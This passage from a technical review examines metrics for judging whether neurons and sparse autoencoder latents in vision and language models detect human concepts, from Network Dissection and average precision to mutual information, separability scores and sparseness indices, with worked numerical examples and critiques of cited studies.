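Without labels, researchers can still estimate precision by asking people to look at the inputs that activate a unit most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two image networks of the same design, one trained to recognise objects and the other scenes, such as bedrooms and streets. For each unit they took the top 60 images, cut each one down to the region that activated the unit, and showed them to online workers. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. The researchers mixed in three images that did not belong, to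 catch careless answers. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme.

About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Zhou and colleagues used the 75% cutoff only to choose units for their charts of theme types, but Gale and colleagues treat it as the standard for calling a unit an "object detector".

In the scene network's last convolutional stage, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. Among the rest, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, although nobody had given the network labels for any of these objects. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and such a unit can have perfect precision for "lamp" and still miss most lamps. If a collection has 1,200 photographs of lamps, the top 60 images can contain at most 5% of them, so the score has almost no bearing on recall. The workers also chose the theme after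 seeing the images, which makes a good fit more likely than if they had chosen it beforehand.

A fixed number of inputs doesn't suit every unit either. Nearly all of Unit B's top 60 inputs would come from the target class. But Unit A responds to only 19 inputs, so the other 41 in its top 60 would be arbitrary inputs with an activation of zero.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with labelled pixels. Its image collection, Broden, has labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and most of these labels mark which pixels the concept occupies. The five-step method applies to convolutional units and uses their whole feature maps instead of averages.

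1. Record the unit's feature map for every image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image labels and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either, counting over all images that have labels of the concept's type.
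5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if that score is above 0.04.

The score in step 4 is IoU, computed over pixels instead of whole inputs. A cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. If the concept and the unit's marked region are the same size, only about 8% of each has to overlap with the other. The cutoff is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025.

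The fixed threshold also limits which concepts can pass. If a unit's marked region covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers more than an eighth of them, the IoU stays below 0.04 even when every marked pixel lies inside the concept. A unit for sky could fail for this reason in a collection of landscapes. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank, so the counts are better for comparing networks than for judging one unit.

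To check the labels, raters looked at 15 highlighted images per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to. Any unit whose feature is missing from Broden gets a low score, however selective it is.

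Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special. They replaced the 256 units of the same last layer with 256 random mixtures of them by rotating the space of activations. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network could undo the rotation in its next step, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network, at least, single units matched human concepts far better than arbitrary directions did.

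### Searching language models for concept units

Text has no pixels to label, so researchers usually represent a concept by examples with and without it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes the procedure as choosing a set of inputs and a rule that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. Average precision is a popular rule.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) introduced this search for "expert units" in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. For each of 1,641 concepts, they collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contained it and a similar range of sentences that didn't. They then ranked the sentences by each unit's highest activation in them and calculated the unit's AP. In RoBERTa-large, a language model with 221,184 units of the kind they examined, a typical word meaning had seven units with an AP of at least 0.95.

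These scores depend heavily on the negative sentences. For 1,344 of the concepts, the negative sentences did not contain the keyword, so a unit that responded to the word "note" in any sense could get a perfect score for "note" as a reminder. For the other 297, the negative sentences used the same word in a different sense. Scores for these concepts were much more varied, and many of the concepts had no unit that scored well.

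Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, checked how stable the search is by repeating it eight times with different samples of sentences. The sets of units it found overlapped by about 80%. They settled on 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences per concept, and counted a unit as an expert if its average precision passed a cutoff, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. In a model with 12 billion parameters, concepts that people judged similar tended to share expert units. At the lowest cutoff, this overlap had a correlation of 0.79 with people's similarity judgments, close to the 0.84 between different people's judgments.

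With 400 positives among 1,400 sentences, a unit with no association with the concept has an AP of about 0.29, so a unit with an AP of 0.4 leans towards the concept. They instead treat 0.5 as the dividing line between negative and positive association, which would be right for AUC. Their lowest cutoff is therefore stricter than they suggest.

Other researchers prefer AUC. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, assigns each neuron to the concept with the highest AUC. If most of a neuron's activations on the concept are negative, the study uses 1 − AUC instead. This rule makes the score depend on where zero lies, which AUC alone does not. For example, a neuron that averages −1 on the concept and −2 elsewhere could have an AUC of 0.95 but get a score of 0.05.

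#### Units for personality traits

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) applies the AP search to five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. Harada and Hamada took the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one trait, and prompted the model to name the trait for each statement. They recorded the activation of every unit in the model's MLP layers (the layers that contain its neurons) at the last token, then calculated each unit's AP for each trait against the other four. Most of the analysis used Meta's Llama 3 8B.

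For each trait they kept the 1,000 units with the highest AP. These units were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19 of the model's 32 layers, although many units for agreeableness appeared in the first layers. In larger sets containing the top 10% of units for each trait, every pair of traits shared far fewer units than independent random sets would.

Several features of the design make these results hard to interpret. Each trait has only 12 statements, while the model has about 459,000 such units. If all their activations were random, the best 1,000 units for a trait would still have AUCs above roughly 0.77. The search keeps 1,000 units however well they score, and repeating it with shuffled labels would show how many score better than chance would explain. The scoring also partly explains the small overlap. Statements about one trait are negative examples for the others, so a unit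 that ranks extraversion statements at the top has to rank the rest lower. By a rough calculation, even random activations would give less than half the overlap expected of independent sets. Finally, the model prepares its answer at the last token, so some units may track the word it is about to produce.

Harada and Hamada also changed the activations of the selected units. They raised units for a target trait to near the top of their range and lowered units for the correct trait to near the bottom. A simple classifier that read the trait from layer 16 then switched to the target in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The model's own answers were harder to change. The best success rate was around 50%, and attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced extraversion. These experiments used the top 30% of units for each trait, a set so large that it must include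 many weakly selective ones, so the results are weak evidence about the best 1,000.

### Testing the scores with altered labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to measure how well a short description, such as "dogs", fits a unit. They showed that the methods of 19 earlier studies, including those of Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues, all compare the unit's activations with the presence of the described concept in each input. They then compared 18 metrics.

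Some of their metric names are the reverse of the usual ones because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as the prediction, the opposite of using the unit as a detector. Their "recall" is therefore the detector's precision, and vice versa. They also call the detector's AUC "inverse AUC" and its AP "inverse AUPRC". The names below are for the unit as a detector.

The opening example is a unit that responds to pets. The input set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the dogs and the cat.

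| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Everything that activates the unit is both a pet and an animal, so precision gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad. Recall gives "pet" the same score as a description that is too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than both alternatives.

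Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The *missing labels test* starts with the correct concept for a unit and deletes a random half of its positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. They scaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001, both for real units from vision and language models and for simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed only if this happened more than 90% of the time in every test. The table shows the results for real units.

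| Metric | Name in the paper | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | same | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | same | 99% | 99% |
| F1 | same | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | same | 94% | 100% |
| AP, concept predicting unit | AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| AP, unit predicting concept | inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% |
| Precision | recall | 99% | 0% |
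| Recall | precision | 46% | 100% |
| AUC, unit predicting concept | inverse AUC | 53% | 100% |
| AUC, concept predicting unit | AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Mean activation difference | same | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | same | 24% | 70% |

The first five passed, including Pearson correlation, which also works for graded features. But Pearson correlation fails the extra labels test when researchers calculate it from a sample that heavily over-represents the most activating inputs.

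AUC and the mean activation difference fail because of rare concepts. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 1 for a share *g* of the inputs, exactly those with the feature, and 0 for the rest. After half the labels are gone, the remaining labelled inputs all still activate the unit. So does a share *g*/(2 − *g*) of the unlabelled ones. AUC therefore falls only from 1 to

1 − *g* / (2(2 − *g*)).

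The drop is 0.026 if the feature is present in 10% of the inputs, 0.0025 at 1%, and a negligible 0.00025 at 0.1%. The difference between the two means falls by twice as much, which is still very little for a rare feature. Nearly all of the many unlabelled inputs are inactive, so a few active ones hardly affect the comparison. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the feature is.

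AUC still gives the correct label the higher score in this noise-free example. With real units, noise in the data could easily hide a difference of 0.0003, and judging by the 53% in the table, it often does. This matters most for sparse autoencoder latents, many of which respond to well under 1% of inputs.

The AP used to search for concept units passes on real units, but in the simulation it fails the extra labels test for a concept that is present in half the inputs. Doubling the labels then makes almost every input positive, so any ranking has an AP near 1. At a base rate of 10%, doubling the labels lowers the score by 0.4, and for rare concepts by nearly 0.5, so the failure hardly matters for most searches.

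In a further experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with a known function, such as the output units of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AP with the concept as the predictor at 0.84. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, the detector's AUC 0.76, and the detector's AP 0.69. The detector's AP probably did worst partly because the experiment ranked all concepts together, which favours common concepts, whose chance level of AP is higher. This problem doesn't arise when researchers rank units for one concept at a time, but it is a good reason not to compare AP between concepts with different base rates.

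Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Cosine similarity passes both, but when they added 1 to every activation of a set of units with known concepts, its score in the matching experiment fell below 0.05, while every other metric's score stayed the same. The tests also evaluate only a metric's formula, not the cutoff applied to its values. IoU passes, but a unit can count as a detector in Network Dissection with an IoU of 0.04.

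Sensitivity to missing labels can be a drawback when the labels really are incomplete. Some researchers generate new inputs for a concept and use an existing collection as negative examples, even though some of that collection contains the concept too. Fedzechkina and colleagues suspected this problem when a larger set of negative sentences made their results less stable. A sentence about cats, for example, may also mention dogs. AUC and the mean activation difference are useful with such labels because a few unlabelled examples barely affect them. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining them with a metric that passes their tests.

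Many studies measure only the precision of the top inputs, partly because this requires people to look at just a few dozen inputs per unit. F1, IoU and correlation require a label for every input or a careful estimate from a sample. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces the labelling by choosing the most informative inputs for people to label and correcting for the non-uniform sampling. With this method, estimating the correlation took about one thirtieth of the labelling that a uniform sample would need.

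## Measures for graded features and whole response distributions

Detection scores treat a feature as present or absent, but many features take a range of values. A review can be mildly or furiously negative, and a line can lie at any angle. If each input is labeled with the feature's numerical value, a researcher can measure how closely a unit's activation follows that value.

### Correlation and explained variance

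The usual measure is the *Pearson correlation* between the activation *a* and the feature's strength *f*:

*r* = average of (*a* − *μ*a)(*f* − *μ*f) / (*σ*a*σ*f),

where *μ* and *σ* are means and standard deviations over the input set. It runs from −1 to 1. Its square, *r*², is the share of the activation's variance that a straight-line relation with the feature explains.

Suppose a unit's activation is 3*f* + *g* + noise, where *f*, *g* and the noise are independent and have variances of 1, 4 and 1. Multiplying *f* by 3 multiplies its variance by 9, so the three parts contribute 9, 4 and 1 to a total variance of 14. The feature *f* explains 9/14 of this variance, or 64%, and its correlation with the activation is 0.80.

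The *signal-to-interference ratio* is the variance that a feature contributes to a unit's activation, divided by the variance from everything else. For *f* it is 9/(4 + 1), or 1.8. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio in a model of how networks change with size. The ratio equals *r*²/(1 − *r*²), so it carries the same information as the correlation, but it has a convenient threshold at 1. Above 1, the feature contributes more variance than all other influences together, which can be true of at most one feature per unit. If the signal and the interference are both bell-shaped, a ratio of *s* also means that the activation provides ½ log₂(1 + *s*) bits of information about the feature, which is 0.74 bits for *f*.

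The division into shares depends on Dravid and colleagues' assumption that features are uncorrelated. If *f* and *g* had a correlation of 0.5 and the formula for the unit stayed the same, the total variance would be 20. *f* would then explain 80% of the variance and *g* 61%, as measured by their squared correlations with the unit, for a total of 141%.

If nobody has measured the feature's strength, a language model can supply the values. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a 2023 method in which the model reads a short description of a neuron and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

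Correlation also captures only straight-line relations. If a unit responds most to lines at 45° and its response falls off symmetrically on either side, its activation has zero correlation with the angle over the range from 0° to 90°, even if the angle fully determines the activation. A measure based on the tuning curve can capture this relation. It computes the unit's mean activation at each angle and divides the variance of these means by the total variance. Spearman correlation, which replaces activations and feature values with their ranks, handles curved relations only if they always rise or always fall. It also performs badly on units that respond rarely. In an experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues with units of known function, Spearman correlation scored only 0.09, far below Pearson correlation. They explain that the many inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit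 largely determine the score.

### Rare features

Explained variance depends on how common the feature is in the input set. Suppose a feature is either present or absent, and its presence raises a unit's activation by 10 standard deviations of the unit's noise. If a share *p* of the inputs has the feature, it contributes 100*p*(1 − *p*) times as much variance as the noise.

| Share of inputs with the feature | Variance explained | Correlation | Signal-to-interference ratio |
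|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.98 | 25 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.95 | 9 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.30 | 0.1 |

Every row describes the same unit. The feature dominates the unit's response whenever it is present, and a threshold halfway between the two response levels would misclassify fewer than one input in a million. But in the last row the feature seems only weakly related to the unit's response, because noise on the 99.9% of inputs without the feature makes up most of the variance.

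Unit B has a milder form of the problem. Its target class explains 59% of its variance when one input in ten belongs to that class, and would explain 80% if half the inputs did. For Unit A the figure is 4%. Correlation is therefore good for choosing between descriptions of one unit on one input set, but a low correlation for a rare feature is weak evidence that the feature matters little to the unit.

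### Changing the feature directly

All these measures describe how activations and features vary together in a collection. *Drive*, the amount by which a feature itself changes the activation, is a different quantity. In the first example, the drive of *f* is 3 because raising *f* by 1 raises the activation by 3, regardless of the variance of *f* or what else tends to occur with it.

A feature can correlate with a unit's activation without affecting it, if it tends to occur with a feature that does. Suppose that a third feature, *h*, has no effect on the unit but has a correlation of 0.9 with *f*, whose correlation with the activation is 0.80. The correlation between *h* and the activation is then 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.72, so *h* seems to explain 52% of the variance. Yet changing *h* while keeping *f* fixed would not change the activation. A researcher could also discover this with a regression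 on both features, but only if they had thought to measure *f*.

One way to measure drive is to edit the input. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for latents that seemed to respond to reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's *d* between reasoning and other text. They then found the tokens that most activated each latent and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

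When inserting tokens had little effect on a latent, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No latent that Ma and colleagues examined tracked reasoning in all the tests. Their criteria were strict, and they judged each latent by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, which makes an effect easier to find. Even so, the result is strong evidence against interpreting a large *d* as a response to reasoning itself. Texts that contain reasoning also contain more words such as "wait" and "but", and a latent that responds to these words will separate texts with reasoning from texts without it very well.

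Ma and colleagues suggest that the training of sparse autoencoders favours such cues. In their simplified model, a cue always lies along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning varies over many. The sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every latent and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the cue has a strength of 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.2, the cue's latent falls to 0.8. If the activity from the rest of the reasoning has the same overall strength but is spread over 400 directions, its typical value along each is only 0.05, and the penalty removes almost all of it. The model leaves out how an autoencoder learns its directions, so it gives only a possible reason for the experimental result.

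The other way to measure drive is to add the feature's direction to the activations of the layer below. Before its ReLU, a neuron computes **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the list of activations it receives. Adding an amount *δ* of a direction **d** changes the result by *δ*(**w** · **d**), regardless of which features usually occur together.

Both methods have pitfalls. Editing a text rarely changes only one feature, and inserting words at random also makes the text less fluent. The direction of a feature is an estimate. If it is calculated as the average activations for inputs with the feature minus those for inputs without it, it also includes whatever tends to accompany the feature. A ReLU neuron far below its threshold may stay at zero after a small addition and respond strongly to a larger one, so it is best to try several amounts.

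### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class:

*I*(*A*; *C*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *A*), with *H*(*C*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*).

*H*(*C*) is the entropy of the class, which measures the uncertainty about it before seeing the activation, and *H*(*C* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For ten equally common classes, *H*(*C*) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is the most information about the class that any unit can provide.

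| Unit | Class selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal activation for all ten classes | 0 | 0 |
| On for one class, off for nine | 1 | 0.47 |
| On for five classes, off for five | 0.38 | 1 |
| A different level for each class, from 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 3.32 |
| Unit A | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Unit B | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The unit with ten levels identifies the class of every input, but its class selectivity index is low because its activation for the top class is only twice the average for the others. A unit that responds to just one class has the highest possible index, but it is usually silent, which leaves nine possible classes. Mutual information is the same for a unit that responds only to sharks and one that responds to everything except sharks. It does not depend on the scale or zero point of the activations, and it can detect curved relations that correlation misses.

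Morcos and colleagues trained small image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Units in the networks trained with it had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information. Someone who used only the class selectivity index would conclude that batch normalisation makes units less informative about classes.

Mutual information doesn't show which classes a unit distinguishes, and it is harder to estimate than a mean. A common method sorts the activations into bins and counts how often each class falls into each bin. Chance differences between the counts inflate the estimate. With 1,000 inputs, ten classes and 20 equally filled bins, a unit with no preference would score about 0.12 bits on average, seven times the true value for Unit A. The researcher can estimate this bias by repeating the calculation with shuffled labels,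 then subtract it.

### The concept separability score

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use a close relative of mutual information to compare a model's own neurons with sparse autoencoder latents. Their *concept separability score* measures how far apart a unit's distributions of activations for different concepts lie. Let *fᵢ* be the distribution for concept *i* out of *k*, and let *M* be the average of all *k* distributions. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

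JSD = *H*(*M*) − (1/*k*) Σ *H*(*fᵢ*),

and the unit's score is

*D* = √(JSD / log₂ *k*).

The score is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. When all concepts are equally common, the divergence equals the mutual information between activation and concept. A layer's score is the average of *D* over its units.

Because of the square root, moderate scores make a unit seem more informative than it is. With 14 concepts, a unit that scores 0.405 provides 0.62 of a possible 3.81 bits, and one that scores 0.680 provides 1.76 bits.

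Fereidouni and colleagues make one exception to the formula by assigning a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to a single concept. Without this exception, a unit that is active for only one class out of ten would score just 0.38 if zeros count as activations. The exception also favours sparse autoencoders in the comparison, because it can raise the scores of latents that are usually inactive, but not of neurons that are active on every input, as nearly all those in the original models are. The layer averages do not show how much of the difference comes from such latents.

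#### Latents compared with neurons

The study covers Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two of the five datasets label words, one by part of speech (4 classes) and one by type of name (7). The other three label texts by news topic (4), emotion (6) or type of encyclopedia entry (14, from DBpedia).

For each concept, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest mean activation, then calculated the share of all listed units that appeared on every list. For parts of speech, this share was about 38% for Gemma's neurons and 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. For the 14 classes of DBpedia, it was nearly 9% for the neurons. On every dataset, the share was lower for an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents than for the smaller one.

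A weakness of the count is that a unit with a high background level, like Unit B, can appear on every list even if its activations separate the concepts well. The separability score takes such differences into account. In the table, "active" is the average number of latents active at once.

| Units | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | DBpedia | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
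| Gemma, 16,000 latents, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma, 65,000 latents, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| Gemma, 65,000 latents, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek latents | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

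Latents score higher than neurons in every comparison, and for a given number of latents, the sparser autoencoder scores higher. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, both because of the exception for single-concept units and because some latents are rarely active. Such latents supply few values for each concept, and distributions estimated from few values tend to overlap less than the true ones.

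#### Suppressing one concept

Fereidouni and colleagues then checked whether separability has practical value. They altered activations in the last block of each model to try to make it fail on one concept, such as business news, while still labelling the others correctly. They recorded the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others, as well as the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

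The bluntest method, full masking, sets the units with the highest activations for the target concept to zero. Four partial methods reduce activations more selectively. One of them, which the study introduces, uses the distributions directly. If an activation *x* lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's mean for the target concept *i*, the method replaces it with

(1 − *π*) *x*, where *π* = *fᵢ*(*x*) / Σ *fₘ*(*x*).

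Here *π* is the probability that the activation came from the target concept, assuming all concepts are equally likely beforehand. An activation typical of business news alone drops almost to zero, while one equally typical of all four news topics loses only a quarter of its value.

On Gemma, this method was more selective with latents than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. On DBpedia, suppressing neurons lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on the target concept and 1.3 points on the others. Suppressing latents from the sparser of the two large autoencoders lowered it by 41.1 and 1.2 points. Full masking did better with latents than with neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. On parts of speech, full masking of latents was useless because it lowered accuracy just as much on the other concepts as on the target.

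The overall conclusion that autoencoders allow more precise control leaves out how much more they damaged DeepSeek's prediction of ordinary text. Using latents instead of neurons made the new method more selective in accuracy on four of the five datasets, but it raised perplexity by between 1.3 and 7.1, compared with between 0.03 and 0.27 for neurons.

Across both models, Fereidouni and colleagues found that a layer's separability score had a correlation of 0.771 with the average selectivity of the partial methods and 0.657 with that of full masking. These figures combine neurons, which score low on both measures, with latents, which mostly score high on both. Any other difference between neurons and latents could therefore produce much of the correlation. For the new method alone, the correlation is 0.744 over all 35 combinations of dataset and type of unit, but 0.54 over the 25 that involve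 latents. Separability does seem to help predict how selectively a concept can be suppressed, though less well than the correlation of 0.771 suggests.

### Separable but not monosemantic

Fereidouni and colleagues treat a higher separability score as a sign of greater monosemanticity. They argue that a unit may still count as monosemantic if it responds to several concepts at clearly different levels. This departs from the usual meaning of the word, because a unit that responds to each of ten classes at a clearly different level scores 1, even if the classes are unrelated.

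*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group of researchers, describes units of this kind as polysemantic. In several language models, many of the neurons examined had high activations for more than one concept, but each concept tended to occupy its own range of activation values. For one neuron in a Llama model, news about computer chips fell in the middle of the range for science and technology. Technology stories at the upper end, such as one about subscription plans, had more to do with business.

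Such well-separated ranges are probably not typical. Haider and colleagues found much more overlap in neurons with lower activations and in early layers. A neuron with the average separability score for news, 0.366 in both models, also provides only about 0.27 of a possible 2 bits. But a few well-separated neurons are enough to show that separability and monosemanticity are different properties.

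A unit can look monosemantic in the images that activate it most and still respond to quite different concepts at lower activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a manual inspection of 128 units from image networks across all ranges of activation. About 85% responded to unrelated concepts, compared with 31% in an earlier study that looked only at the highest range.

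A high separability score is good evidence that a unit's activation helps to tell the chosen concepts apart, which is what matters for suppressing one of them. To assess monosemanticity, a researcher would also have to check how many concepts move the unit away from its resting level and whether those concepts are related. Even then, the answer would cover only the labelled concepts. In a collection of news stories, a latent that responds to both company earnings and cake recipes would seem to respond only to business. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, name this need for labels as the main limitation of the separability score, and note that researchers do not yet agree on how to define or measure monosemanticity.

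## Indices that need no named feature

All the indices so far start from a named feature, but many units respond to things that appear in no set of labels. Sparse autoencoders make the problem worse, because one autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents and nobody knows beforehand what they respond to. Without labels, a researcher can still measure the shape of a unit's response distribution, how similar the inputs that activate it are, or how easily someone could predict its response to a new input.

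### The shape of the response distribution

*Lifetime sparseness* is the degree to which a unit's total response is concentrated on a few inputs. A common measure, which neuroscientists call the Treves–Rolls ratio, is the squared mean over the mean square:

*a* = (average of *r*)² / (average of *r*²),

where *r* is the response to each input. A unit that responds equally to every input scores 1. A unit that responds equally to a share *p* of the inputs, and not at all to the rest, scores *p*. Low values therefore mean sparse responses. Unit A is active on 19 of 1,000 inputs and scores 0.02. Unit B has a mean of 4.2 and a mean square of 18.25, so it scores 0.97.

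Many papers reverse the scale. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* calculates 1 − *a* for units in image networks over 2,000 photographs. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* also divides 1 − *a* by 1 − 1/*n*, so that a unit that responds to only one of *n* inputs scores exactly 1. On this normalized scale, Unit A scores 0.98 and Unit B scores 0.03.

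The other common measure is *kurtosis*, which is high when a distribution has rare extreme values:

kurtosis = average of ((*r* − *μ*)/*σ*)⁴ − 3.

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis gives a normal distribution a score of 0. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response* uses the kurtosis of a simulated neuron's responses to measure its selectivity for images. *Skewness* uses the third power instead of the fourth, subtracts nothing, and is positive when the long tail is on the upper side.

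| Unit | Treves–Rolls ratio | Kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.02 | 48 | 7.0 |
| Unit A reversed (0 where A gives 10, 10 where A gives 0) | 0.98 | 48 | −7.0 |
| Unit B | 0.97 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unit B with 4 subtracted | 0.06 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The ratio depends on where zero is, so subtracting a constant from its activations can make Unit B look sparse. A neuron whose activations average zero would get a ratio of 0, the sparsest possible score, however often it responds. The ratio is therefore unsuitable for neurons that can have negative activations.

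Kurtosis does not depend on the zero point, but it is the same for a unit that is nearly always silent and one that is nearly always active. *Inhibition in the auditory brainstem enhances signal representation and regulates gain* gives this as a reason to report kurtosis only for historical reference. Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers because it raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power. If 999 activations follow a bell curve and one lies ten standard deviations above the mean, that input raises the score from 0 to about 8.

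A more basic limitation is that these measures do not depend on which inputs produced which activations. Shuffling a unit's column of the activation table would leave all of them unchanged. The 19 inputs that activate Unit A could be 19 photographs with nothing in common, and its scores would be the same. For a perfect detector, the Treves–Rolls ratio equals the feature's base rate, so a perfect detector of outdoor scenes scores as far less sparse than a perfect detector of lamps. A unit whose activation is 5 plus the standardised brightness of the image follows brightness exactly, but its ratio is 0.96.

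### Dense neurons with two features

Recordings from macaque visual cortex show how much a dense neuron can be selective for. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* covers V1, where neurons respond to edges and gratings, and V4, where they respond to more complex shapes, textures and colours. The researchers recorded several hundred neurons in each area while monkeys looked at thousands of natural images. They then trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses and used these networks to estimate its response to 1.2 million photographs.

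They used skewness to measure lifetime sparseness and called neurons with a skewness below 2 non-sparse. By this rule, Unit A would be sparse and Unit B non-sparse. Most neurons in both areas were non-sparse, and these tended to fire at a substantial rate even when the screen was grey.

A non-sparse neuron's firing rate could go down as well as up. A V4 neuron, for example, might respond strongly to one kind of texture and fall below its resting rate for a particular arrangement of contours. The images that lowered a neuron's rate most were as similar to one another as the images that raised it most, as measured by DreamSim, an image-comparison program tuned to human judgements of similarity. The researchers predicted each non-sparse V4 neuron's response to an image from the image's similarity to the neuron's most activating and least activating images. These two similarities explained 23%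 of the variance on average, compared with 4% when the two reference images were random.

Most of these responses are the model's predictions. The evidence from recordings is more limited but consistent with them. Of 75 test images, the one with the lowest predicted response usually did push a non-sparse neuron below its resting rate. A sparseness index would rank these neurons as unselective, and a list of their top images would show only one of their two features. The same could happen with neurons in a language model's gated layers, whose activations can also rise above or fall below rest.

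### Resemblance between activating inputs

If a unit responds to one coherent feature, the inputs that activate it should resemble each other. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) based the *MonoSemanticity score* on this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score uses a second network, the encoder, to convert each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The calculation for one unit has five steps.

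1. Compute the embedding of every image in a large and varied set.
2. For every pair of images *n* and *m*, calculate the cosine similarity *s*ₙₘ of their embeddings.
3. Record the unit's activation for every image, and rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Call the results *w*ₙ.
4. Give each pair the weight *w*ₙ*w*ₘ, which is high only if both images activate the unit strongly.
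5. Take the weighted average of the similarities, leaving out pairs of an image with itself:

score = Σ *w*ₙ*w*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *w*ₙ*w*ₘ.

The score can run from −1 to 1. Weighting avoids having to choose a fixed number of top images.

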